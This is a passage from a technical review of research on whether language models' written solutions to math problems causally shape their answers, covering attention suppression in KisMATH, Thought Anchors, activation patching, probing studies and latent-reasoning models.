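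The repair rates are also hard to interpret because Han and colleagues do not report a random control. In Qu and Gomes's experiment, doubling random heads corrected 19% of Llama-3.3-70B's failures, more than the best targeted repair achieved in any of the three smaller models. The interventions and errors differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that disturbing a model can fix a fair number of its mistakes without addressing their cause.

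## Blocking the mathematical expressions in a written solution

Once a model has written part of a solution, it can take numbers from its own text instead of from the problem. In *KisMATH*, Saha and colleagues test how much the answer depends on that text. They extract a graph from each written solution, block the graph's expressions by suppressing attention to them, and measure the effect on the answer. They conclude that the expressions mediate between question and answer, and that models internally realize structures like the graphs. The experiments support a weak form of the first conclusion for school problems, but give little support to the second.

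### From a solution to a graph

The collection has 1,671 problems: 983 from GSM8K, 384 from MATH500 (a set of competition-style problems), and 304 from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2024. Saha and colleagues prompted OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to write the solutions with one step per line and every expression in LaTeX, a typesetting notation. They kept only solutions with the correct answer. They also left out geometry, because a program can't determine from the letter O that O is the midpoint of a line.

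A program finds the expressions in the question, the solution and the answer, and breaks each one into its parts. For example, 13 + 7 = 20 contains 13, 7, 20 and the sum 13 + 7. Two expressions *match* if they are identical or have a part in common. The program then builds the graph backwards:

1. Compare the answer with every earlier expression, starting with the latest.
2. Draw an arrow for each match, then repeat the search from the matching expression, looking only at what comes before it.
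3. Stop on reaching an expression in the question.
4. Delete expressions that have no path to the question, and reverse the arrows so that they run from question to answer.

One GSM8K problem has a three-line solution. Carlton's baseball team has 13 players and Zeke's has 7 more, and the question is how many players the two teams have together.

| Label | Place | Expression |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | Question | 7 |
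| q2 | Question | 13 |
| r1 | "Carlton's team has 13 players" | 13 |
| r2 | "Zeke's team has 13 + 7 = 20 players" | 13 + 7 = 20 |
| r3 | "Total players on both teams: 13 + 20 = 33" | 13 + 20 = 33 |
| a | Answer | 33 |

This assumes that an equation counts as one expression, which seems to be the case because Saha and colleagues repaired some graphs by changing "4 × 5 is 20" to "4 × 5 = 20". The search starts from the answer, 33, and only r3 contains that number. From r3, which contains 13 and 20, it finds r2, r1 and q2. From r2 it finds r1, q2 and q1, and from r1 it finds q2. After the reversal, the graph has eight arrows:

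```
q2         ---> r1
q1, q2, r1 ---> r2
q2, r1, r2 ---> r3
r3         ---> a
```

The printed algorithm contains a small error. It ends a search when the number of earlier expressions is less than or equal to the number in the question, so r1 would get no arrow from q2 and the program would delete it. The condition should be "less than".

A *reasoning path* follows the arrows from an expression in the question, through the solution, to the answer. Zeke's problem has five paths, and the longest runs from q2 through r1, r2 and r3. Saha and colleagues study the five longest paths in each GSM8K graph and the ten longest in each of the other graphs.

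### Equal numbers and unrelated quantities

The arrow from r2 to r3 is correct, because Zeke's 20 players are part of the total. But the program would have drawn it even if the two lines had shared only the number 13, because it checks whether two numbers are equal, not whether they stand for the same quantity.

In another problem in the collection, Rose bought 4 times as many onions and potatoes as Sophia. Rose bought 12 onions and 4 potatoes, so Sophia bought (12 + 4) / 4 = 4 items. The three 4s in this equation are, in order, Rose's potatoes, the multiplier and Sophia's total. Because they match, the graph has an arrow directly from Rose's potatoes to the answer.

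The same rule can make a distractor look necessary. In the problem about Paco's cookies, the answer is 17, which is also the number of sweet cookies he started with. Even a correct solution that never mentions the sweet cookies would produce a graph with an arrow from their number to the answer.

False matches are probably common in the harder problems. The average GSM8K graph has 41 arrows, or about four for each expression in the solution and the answer. MATH500 graphs average about 12 arrows per expression, and AIME graphs about 14. A step in a solution rarely uses 14 earlier expressions, but in a problem about a function of *x*, almost every formula contains *x* and so matches almost every other. The program also missed some links. In about 10% of cases, it lost the connection between question and answer, and the researchers had to edit the solution by hand or drop the problem.

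These errors matter little when the experimenters block every expression in the graph at once, but they matter more for the claim that models follow particular paths.

### Attention suppression and answer entropy

Blocking an expression avoids the risk that the model will correct a changed one. Saha and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Tan, in which models given a solution with an altered number often worked out the right number from the surrounding text and corrected the error.

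Let $S$ be the set of blocked tokens and $a_{ij}$ the attention weight that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$. Suppression sets

$$a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for every } j \in S \text{ and every } i > j,$$

in all layers and attention heads. If $x_{<T}$ is all the text before the answer and $A_0$ is the answer's first token, the model's predictions without and with suppression are

$$P_A = P(A_0 \mid x_{<T}), \qquad P_A^M = P(A_0 \mid x_{<T} \setminus S).$$

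Saha and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty by the *entropy* of each prediction, summed over every token $v$ that could come next:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{v} P(v) \log P(v).$$

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns a probability of 1 to a single next token. When $n$ tokens are equally likely, it is $\log n$, or about 0.69 for two tokens with the natural logarithm.

For Zeke's problem, the experimenters would block r1, r2 and r3. The model could still read the whole question and the words "Total players on both teams", but none of the numbers in the solution. The table shows the average entropy before and after blocking for seven of the fifteen open models, which have between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

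| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.02 → 3.58 | 0.46 → 1.37 | 0.04 → 1.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 → 3.23 | 0.36 → 1.28 | 0.05 → 1.56 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0008 → 0.99 | 0.15 → 0.41 | 0.0003 → 0.34 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.002 → 1.02 | 0.15 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0004 → 0.27 | 0.08 → 0.27 | 0.002 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0002 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.40 | 0.09 → 0.35 |
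| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.02 → 3.92 | 0.40 → 1.53 | 0.04 → 1.77 |

Entropy rose for every model on every collection. Saha and colleagues also compared the two sets of entropies using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance was at least 0.97 for every model on GSM8K, between 0.42 and 0.74 on MATH500, and between 0.31 and 0.98 on AIME.

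Blocking only the expressions on a single reasoning path also raised entropy significantly. The reported *p*-values on GSM8K are below $10^{-300}$, but they probably overstate the evidence, since up to five overlapping paths come from the same problem.

Entropy measures how confident a model is, not whether it is right. After suppression on GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B had an entropy of only 0.27, about the same as if it gave one token a probability of 92% and another 8%. But the first token of its preferred answer changed in 49.6% of the problems, so it was often confident in a different answer.

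Measuring only the first token also makes models hard to compare. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so for the answer 33 the measurement covers only the first 3, and a change from 33 to 38 would not count. Llama 3 models treat any number up to 999 as one token. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of 2.3 with natural logarithms, or 3.3 with base 2. DeepSeek R1 1.5B, which is built on a Qwen model, reached 3.58, above both values, so it must often have given probability to tokens other than digits. That could mean the gaps in the text made it uncertain about more than the value of the answer.

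### Copying the answer from the last line

The last line of the solution to Zeke's problem ends in 33, which is the answer. A model that reads the whole solution can copy this number without following any of the steps. Blocking all the expressions removes the number, so the model should become less certain of the answer even if it wasn't using the rest of the solution.

Blocking a single path has the same problem. When the answer is a single number, only expressions containing that number can match it. The last expression on every reasoning path matches the answer, so each path intervention hides at least one copy of the answer. The experimenters could test whether the 20 in r2 matters by blocking r2 and checking whether the model becomes less likely to write "= 33" in the next line.

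Saha and colleagues argue that mediation is a necessary condition for reasoning, because a written solution with no indirect effect on the answer would be mere decoration. This is reasonable, and their results on GSM8K count against the idea that the solution is decoration. But a model that only copied the last number would also meet this condition. In the abstract on their project page, Saha and colleagues go further than in the paper and call the expressions' causal contribution "constitutive of reasoning", a claim that the copying explanation undermines.

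The experiment also doesn't measure Pearl's indirect effect. In the pen problem, measuring that effect meant swapping in the solution to a version with a different number of pens sold. Suppression instead removes the numbers from a solution that o3 wrote before the tested model saw the problem. The results therefore show that the answer depends on the solution, but they don't test whether the quantities in the question affect the solution.

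### Expressions compared with words

As a control, Saha and colleagues ran a second intervention that blocked everything in the solution except the expressions in the graph, so the model could read "13 + 20 = 33" but not "Total players on both teams". The table shows how often the first token of the answer changed, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K: expressions blocked | GSM8K: rest blocked | MATH500: expressions blocked | MATH500: rest blocked | AIME: expressions blocked | AIME: rest blocked |
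|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.5 | 69.8 | 68 | 63 | 78 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.6 | 10.6 | 27 | 23 | 22 | 38 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 84.5 | 0.9 | 39 | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39.0 | 0.7 | 25 | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3 | 1.6 | 40 | 33 | 21 | 27 |
| Average of all 15 | 70.9 | 10.3 | 37.7 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 30.1 |

On GSM8K, blocking the expressions changed the answer far more often than blocking the words. The contrast is even clearer without Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the fifteen models. The other fourteen changed their answers in only 6% of problems when the words were blocked. Gaps in the text alone therefore can't explain most of the effect of blocking expressions. Copying could still explain it, because the answer stays visible when only the words are blocked.

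For most models, the difference on MATH500 and AIME was not statistically significant. Saha and colleagues used a strict threshold, dividing the usual 0.01 by 45 to account for the number of comparisons. On MATH500, blocking the expressions had the larger effect in all fifteen models, which suggests a small but real difference. On AIME, it had the larger effect in nine of the fifteen.

Saha and colleagues suggest that words matter more in harder problems because they show how the expressions relate. A GSM8K solution has a simple structure that the model has already learned, so a chain of expressions is enough. An AIME solution may depend on words like "since" and "therefore", or on a remark that a condition holds only for some values of *x*. This is plausible, but it explains only why blocking the words does more damage on harder problems.

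Blocking the expressions does less damage on AIME problems than on GSM8K problems, and it isn't clear why. Qwen 3 32B kept the same first token in 87% of AIME problems, compared with 61% of GSM8K problems. The model is unlikely to have worked out most of the AIME answers from the question alone, given that Qwen2.5 32B solved at most 40% of GSM8K problems without written reasoning. Some of the agreement must be coincidence, because Qwen's first token is only one digit. The model may also have seen these well-known competition problems and their answers in training, or expressions outside the graph, which this intervention leaves visible, may have revealed the answer. Testing the models on new problems and blocking every number in the solution would help separate these explanations.

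### Do models follow the paths in the graph?

The claim that models realize the graph internally rests on a different measurement. Zhong and colleagues looked for a graph in hidden states, but Saha and colleagues use only the probabilities that a model gives to o3's text. For a path with solution expressions $r_1, \dots, r_\mu$, they multiply the probabilities of the expressions:

$$P(\mathcal{R}) = \prod_{\delta=1}^{\mu} P(r_\delta \mid x_{<T_\delta}).$$

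Here $x_{<T_\delta}$ is all the text before the expression $r_\delta$. The probability of $r_\delta$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the path's probability is their product, about 0.68.

Saha and colleagues compare this figure with $M$ random "paths" $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}_\kappa$. Each consists of the same number of tokens, drawn from parts of the same solution that are not in the graph. The path's rank is the share of random paths that are less probable:

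$$\text{rank}_M(\mathcal{R}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\kappa=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\left[P(\mathcal{R}) > P(\tilde{\mathcal{R}}_\kappa)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A path that beats 49 of 50 random ones has a rank of 0.98.

The ranks clustered at the top for all fifteen models on all three collections, except for Llama 3.3 70B on AIME. Saha and colleagues say this pattern "hints" that written solutions implicitly realize a structure like the graph.

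The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it mostly compares expressions with ordinary words. After "13 + 20 =", the next number is almost certain. At the start of the line, o3 could have written "Total players", "Altogether" or "Both teams", and another model can't predict which. Words written by a different model may be especially hard to predict. A model could therefore rank the graph's paths highly just because arithmetic is easier to predict than prose.

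The formula also doesn't include the arrows, because it gives each expression's probability after all the preceding text, not just after the previous expression on the path. Any set of equally predictable expressions would score equally well, even if none of them depended on one another. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their product is not the true probability of moving along the path, which would require averaging over all possible text in between. They match the number of tokens to control for length, but matching the kind of text matters more here. A better comparison would use expressions from the same solution that have no arrows between them. An even better test would block one expression and check whether the expressions that depend on it become harder to predict than the others.

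The ranks also showed that nearly all paths were highly probable for some models, while for others a minority contained improbable steps. On AIME, the average log-probability of a path was −0.01 for Qwen 3 32B and −1.76 for DeepSeek R1 32B, which correspond to probabilities of 99% and 17%. Saha and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek is uncertain because a problem can have several valid solutions, and that this uncertainty lets it explore more of them.

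As evidence, they report that DeepSeek's advantage over Qwen grows when each model gets more attempts, but the gap in their figures stays at three points. With one attempt, DeepSeek solved 71.6% of the problems and Qwen 68.6%. With ten attempts, DeepSeek solved 90% and Qwen 87%.

### Which sentences decide the answer

Saha and colleagues took attention suppression from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to a model's own solutions. *Thought Anchors* used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and ten hard competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It included one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

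Bogdan and colleagues blocked one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's token predictions changed in each later sentence. This is close to the test missing from *KisMATH*, because it measures the effect of one step on another instead of only on the final answer. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It calculated that the number is 419,430 in decimal. Blocking that sentence strongly affected two much later sentences, one where the model decided to check the conversion and one where it confirmed the result.

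They also measured importance without blocking anything. In this method, which they call resampling, the model continues the solution 100 times from just after a sentence $S_i$ and 100 times from just before it, where it may write a different sentence $T_i$. The importance of $S_i$ is the difference between the two distributions of final answers, counting only the runs in which $T_i$ meant something different:

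$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right].$$

$A$ stands for the answers with $S_i$ in place and $A'$ for the answers without it. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two answer distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more than calculations. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed to matter most. Both results can be true, because a calculation can supply the answer even when an earlier plan made that calculation inevitable. In the binary problem, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it decided in sentence 13 to convert the number to decimal. That decision led to most of the later calculations and to the correct answer,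 19.

In the GSM8K experiment, Saha and colleagues kept o3's text fixed and measured the answer at the end, which is more like forcing an immediate answer than like resampling. The experiment shows where the model gets the information it uses to answer, but not which part of the solution determined what the answer would be. For necessary quantities, the sentence that says to multiply the number of pens sold by the price may matter more than the line "5 × 3 = 15", because that line follows almost inevitably from it.

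Bogdan and colleagues state that suppression assumes the gaps don't make the model behave abnormally. They checked this by comparing the effects of suppression with those of resampling, which leaves no gaps. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They call these values substantial because suppression is meant to capture direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones. The agreement is better than chance but too weak to show that the gaps are harmless. They also acknowledge as a limitation that suppression makes the model process unfamiliar input. *KisMATH* usually blocks many expressions at once, so the problem could be worse there.

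Their third method looks for attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The sentences these heads attended to most also tended to affect later ones, although the correlation with the resampling results was again weak (0.22). Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the researchers chose the most focused heads, and to 37.3% when they chose other heads, mostly at random, from the same layers. This control is stricter than Qu and Gomes's, whose random heads came from other layers. But the difference appeared only once more than a quarter of the heads were off.

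### Subtracting the effect of control tokens

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, deal with general damage by measuring it and subtracting it. They use activation patching. The model reads a question with written reasoning and a final answer, and the experimenters replace the hidden states of the reasoning tokens at one layer with states from a run without the reasoning. Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the resulting drop in the answer's log-probability, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the average drop after patching equally many random tokens from elsewhere in the text. Both count as 0 if the probability rises. The *CoT Mediation Index* is

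$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}},$$

with safeguards that prevent division by very small numbers. If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching the control tokens lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Drops of 0.003 and 0.001 would give the same score, so a high index doesn't always mean a large effect.

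On twenty questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions, the index, averaged across layers, was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger Phi-4, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and 0 for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that models can bypass their written reasoning and that training for reasoning makes them rely on it more. The rows for Phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in their results are identical, which suggests a copying error in at least one.

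The low scores are compatible with the large effects that Saha and colleagues found in Qwen models, because attention suppression cuts off the blocked tokens in every layer, while this method replaces their states at only one. By that layer, later tokens may already have received the information they carry. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues make the same point and warn that a model may have used the reasoning even when the score is near 0.

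The source of the copied states could also lower the scores. According to the paper, they come from the same token positions in the run without reasoning, where "Final answer" and the answer directly follow the question. Some of the copied states may therefore contain the answer. The reasoning is also usually longer than that ending, and the paper doesn't explain what replaces the states at positions past the end of the shorter text.

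The GSM8K results come from DialoGPT-large, an old chat model, on twenty problems. The index ranged from 0 to 0.87 and was 0 in five problems, including the one about Betty's wallet. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe some cases as right for the right reasons and others as right for the wrong reasons. But the model only assigned probabilities to solutions that already included the reasoning and the answer; it didn't write any of them. Without the reasoning, it gave the correct answer a probability below 1% in every problem. The index is more useful as an idea for improving *KisMATH* than as evidence about mathematical reasoning. The natural control in *KisMATH* would be to block equally many numbers that don't contain the answer.

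### Steps and quantities that the answer does not need

A newer method uses a graph that doesn't depend on matching numbers. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, draw an arrow to a step from the earlier steps needed to derive it, based on their meaning. They then compare this graph with how much the model's predictions depend on each earlier step. If $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the steps, $Y$ the answer and $q$ the problem, the total dependence is

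$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_i;\, A_{<i} \mid q) + I(Y;\, A_{\le n} \mid q),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the earlier steps help to predict the later one once the problem is known. Liu and colleagues call dependence *faithful* if it comes from the steps that support the prediction and *unfaithful* if it comes from others. They also separate steps that lead to the answer from steps that don't.

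Suppose a solution to the pen problem first calculates that 14 − 5 = 9 red pens remain, and then that the shop receives 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. The 9 doesn't affect the money. If removing the first line changes the probability of answering 15, the answer's dependence on that line is unfaithful. Across mathematical and other multi-step problems, Liu and colleagues found that models' answers were less certain when they depended more on steps that didn't support them. This dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answers were correct.

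This is closer to the question of distractors, but it concerns steps in the solution and always leaves the problem visible. The experiments in *KisMATH* also never block the quantities in the question, so they can't compare the effect of hiding a necessary quantity with that of hiding a distractor. Such a comparison would be limited anyway, because GSM8K contains few distractors and o3's correct solutions usually leave them out.

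Blocking the question's numbers while the finished solution is visible would reveal little, because a model can read "5 × 3 = 15" without looking back at the 5 in the question. The experimenters would have to block them before the model writes its first line. In the problem about Paco's cookies, hiding the 26 or the 9 should then make the line "26 − 9 = 17" much less likely, while hiding the number of sweet cookies, or how many of them Paco ate, should have little effect. If the question asked about sweet cookies instead, the two pairs of numbers should switch roles.

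## Whether values are worked out before or during the written solution

A model's answer can depend on its written solution even if the model had worked out some of the values before it started writing. Suppose the pen problem asks how many pens are left altogether. Before writing, the model might identify the quantities it will need: the two starting stocks, their total and the number of pens sold. It might also compute the total, 20, and the answer, 15. But a model could identify the quantities early and start computing only when it writes "14 + 6 =", so evidence about when it computes values doesn't show when it selects quantities. The probes on the iGSM model suggested that a model can select quantities early. Newer experiments mostly test when models compute the values.

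### When each value becomes readable

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, use problems without a story, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write its solution. For this problem, the model copies both equations and works out that B is 5, then copies the equation for A again, substitutes 5 for B, and ends with "A = 6". The letters, digits and signs vary, but every value is a single digit. The problems come in five levels, each with a fixed layout, and the fourth adds a distractor such as C = 4 + 5. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters solved nearly all the problems, though the smallest struggled with the harder levels.

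The experimenters trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value. They counted a value as readable from the first token at which a probe in any layer exceeds 90% accuracy. The table shows the best probe accuracy, in percent, before and after Qwen2.5-7B starts its solution.

| Problem | Value | Calculations needed | Before | During |
|---|---|---|---|---|
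| A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 1 | 35.8 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | B | 1 | 47.7 | 100 |
| | A | 2 | 17.2 | 100 |
| | C (distractor) | 1 | 43.7 | 23.7 |

In all nine models, the only needed values that passed the threshold before the solution were those the problem stated outright, like B = 2. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute their answers while writing the solution and that the solution faithfully reflects this computation.

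The scores of 100% during the solution are less informative than they look, because they include tokens where the model has already written the value. The timing is better evidence, since the probe for B passes the threshold in the line "B = 5" shortly before the 5 appears. An accuracy of about 50% before the solution also suggests that the model has partly worked out the values by then. Always guessing the most common digit would probably score about 18%, since several models' probes for A score almost exactly that.

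Kudo and colleagues suggest that C is hard to read because the model doesn't compute unnecessary values. But before the solution starts, C is almost as readable as B, so Qwen seems to process the two similarly at that stage. The large gap appears only once the model writes out B and never mentions C. In the models outside the Qwen family, B was 7 to 13 points more readable than C before the solution, which may be weak evidence of early selection. However, B also comes earlier in the text, so a probe could read it from more tokens.

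Qwen selects the right equations, because it solves every problem of this kind without writing out C. The experiments don't show how it does this, since the distractor is always the third equation and a model could learn from the three examples to copy the first two. Giving it 50 mixed examples instead hardly changed the probe results, but Kudo and colleagues leave open how the problem determines what the model writes. Asking for C instead of A in the same problem would test this, since C would then be necessary and B the distractor.

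### Reading the value or reading the sum

The first version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), concluded instead that models solve one-step sub-problems while reading, including unneeded ones, an approach the researchers called "brute force". Before the solution began, probes on the same Qwen model read B with 99.2% accuracy and the distractor C with 99.1%. Models worked out a value during the written solution only if it took two or more steps.

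The change probably comes from how the researchers trained the probes. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would cover nearly all of them. A probe could then learn that hidden states encoding "2 + 3" go with the label 5, even if the model had never computed 5. In the final version, the test problems share no expressions with the probe's training problems, and the early accuracy for one-step values falls to about half. These probes can still recognize a value from an unfamiliar sum, since they do so just before the model writes it. So the evidence that models finish simple sub-problems before writing is weak.

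The first version also tested whether the model used the early states. The experimenters ran the model on two problems that differed only in the last number of B's equation, say 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They then took the states from which the probe could read B in one run and copied them into the other. When the model wrote its own solution, its final answer changed to match the copied states in all 2,000 problems. If the experimenters made it keep the original solution, the answer matched that solution every time. Any influence of the early states on the answer therefore passed through the written solution.

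This result doesn't show that the model had computed B early. The patched tokens appear to have been the changed digit and the punctuation mark after it, so the patch may have made the model copy "2 + 3" into its solution instead of "2 + 4".

### Where the written numbers come from

For the final version, the experimenters ran Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of problems with different numbers and copied hidden states between the runs, for one equation and four layers at a time. They kept the surrounding text fixed and let the model produce only one number. Patching the solution's copy of "B = 2 + 3" changed the 5 in "B = 5", but patching that equation in the problem had almost no effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the line "B = 5" and not on the earlier sum, so the model seems to reuse the written value instead of calculating it again. In most models outside the Qwen family, the problem's tokens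 still weakly influenced B.

The required format makes this outcome likely, because the solution repeats every equation before working it out, so the model never has to look back at the problem for a number. Shorter formats gave somewhat different probe results. When the examples showed only "B = 5, A = 6", the best probe accuracy for B before the solution was 69.7%. When they showed only the final answer, it was 69.1%, and the model still solved 77.8% of the problems. Qwen can therefore do much of the calculation without writing it down, and it seems to do more of it early when the examples show less working.

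### Moving a state from a written solution into a direct answer

If the values emerge as the model writes, states from the written solution might be able to supply them to a run without one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested this on 25 tasks, including GSM8K, as follows:

1. Ask the model to solve a problem step by step, and save the hidden state of every token it writes at a late layer.
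2. Give it the same problem with an instruction to state only the answer.
3. Replace the hidden state of the prompt's last token with one of the saved states, and let the model continue freely.

They call a saved state *recovering* if the model then gives the correct answer and *failed* if it doesn't. On average, 17% of the states were recovering for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On GSM8K, the figures were 26% and 30%. Without patching, the two models answered only 9% and 20% of the GSM8K problems correctly when told to state just the answer.

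A recovering state might contain the finished answer, or it might only get the model to start working out the problem. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, which introduced the method, provides evidence for the second explanation. The table shows how often different patches into Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answer on GSM8K.

| Patches | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
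| From a verb in the solution | 41.8 |
| From a word for a person or thing in the problem | 36.1 |
| From the result of a calculation | 19.2 |
| From a number going into a calculation | 13.2 |
| From the first quarter of the solution | 33.6 |
| From the last quarter of the solution | 22.0 |
| After which the model wrote out full reasoning | 62.5 |
| After which the model wrote only an answer | 10.8 |

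States from verbs and early tokens worked best. This suggests that the states did not mainly supply finished values, since states from results and from the end of the solution should then have worked best. When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right 10.8% of the time, barely above the 8.7% it achieved without a patch. Most of the success came when the patch made the model write out steps despite the instruction not to.

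Many of the patches may have worked just by getting the model to solve the problem step by step. When the model was allowed a long enough response, patching from a single early position and layer, the same for every problem, recovered the answer to 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% that Llama solves when asked to show its steps. Late states did best only when the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, which suggests that some late states do contain the answer.

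In one rescued problem, Imma feeds her 3 cats twice a day with 60 grams of food, and the question is how many days 720 grams will last. Llama's original step-by-step solution left out the number of cats, which is necessary, and answered 6. Patching from the word "need", near the start of that solution, made the model begin again with "need to find out how many days" and divide 720 by 3 × 120 to get 2. The patched state came before the calculation, so it probably did not contain the 2. It may not have contained the information that the 3 was necessary either, because the whole problem was still in the model's context and the model may have done better on a second attempt.

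### What distinguishes the states that work

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to tell recovering states from failed ones, then tested them on new problems. They measured how often a probe scored a random recovering state above a random failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. On GSM8K, it was 0.77 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

Early states work more often than late ones, so the probes could have succeeded just by detecting position. To check, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate the same. Probes trained on the shuffled labels did much worse, so the original probes had detected something besides position. They may still have relied on the type of word, since verbs work about three times as often as numbers going into a calculation. They may also have relied on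 the difficulty of the problem, since correct solutions contain more states that work than incorrect ones do.

To find out how much a single change could achieve, the researchers averaged each question's recovering states into $c_q^+$ and its failed states into $c_q^-$. They then calculated

$$d_q \propto c_q^{+} - 0.5\,c_q^{-}$$

and rotated the hidden state at the end of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction. As a comparison, they also used the average direction over all questions in a task. The GSM8K accuracies, in percent, show that the two had different effects.

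| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to state only the answer | 9 | 20 |
| With the average GSM8K direction | 32 | 44 |
| With the question's own direction | 86 | 83 |
| Told to reason step by step | 85 | 90 |

Across all 25 tasks, the average direction gave no benefit, and Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that the useful directions are specific to each question. On GSM8K, however, the average direction produced about a third of the full gain. Averaging over 1,300 questions must remove nearly everything specific to any one of them, so this part of the gain probably comes from prompting the model to calculate in writing.

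Llama still needed written steps on GSM8K with the question-specific directions, but it wrote an average of 39 tokens per problem, compared with 179 in its ordinary step-by-step solutions. In one problem, Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars. Llama's direct answer was 121, but with the direction it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71" without showing how it got the 50. Either the model computed the 50 internally or the direction supplied it, as the direction was built from an earlier solution that contained "$100 / 2 = $50".

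The comparison with step-by-step reasoning is also unfair, because the researchers need the correct answer to sort the states used to build each question's direction. They trained a model to predict the direction from the direct-answer prompt alone, but accuracy did not improve. The experiment shows that a hidden state leading to a short, correct solution usually exists, but not that the model can find that state without help.

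### Models that reason in hidden states

Some models are trained to reason without writing anything. After reading the problem, they produce a series of hidden states called *latent thoughts*, each of which becomes the input for the next step. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) studied two such training methods, Coconut and CODI, mainly in small GPT-2 models with six latent thoughts.

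One task, ProsQA, requires following links between concepts to reach a target, much like tracing a dependency graph. Earlier researchers had reported that Coconut's latent thoughts resemble a search, in which the first thoughts assign probability to several reachable concepts and later ones concentrate it on those that lead to the target. This looks like a model working out which parts of the graph matter.

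Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model called Pause-as-thought. It goes through the same training stages as Coconut, but uses fixed learned tokens in place of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back into itself. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on feeding back hidden states, which was supposed to carry out the search. Ordinary GPT-2, without this extra training, did not show the pattern, so the measurement alone did not create it.

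The researchers checked whether the thoughts affect the answer by removing them at test time and measuring accuracy, shown here in percent. The third model is a version of Coconut whose training mixes up some of the stages.

| Model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
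| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Coconut's ProsQA accuracy hardly changed, although its latent thoughts contained the readable pattern. Patching gave a similar result. When the experimenters ran the model on a different problem, copying in the latent thoughts from the original problem did nothing to restore the original output, while copying in the states of the original prompt restored much of it.

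The latent thoughts have some effect on ProsQA answers. Strongly amplifying them along the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive changed more answers than amplifying random directions, so Aswal and colleagues describe their influence as a matter of degree. But the effect required large amplification, which may push the model into states that never occur in normal use. It is therefore weak evidence that the thoughts matter when the model runs undisturbed.

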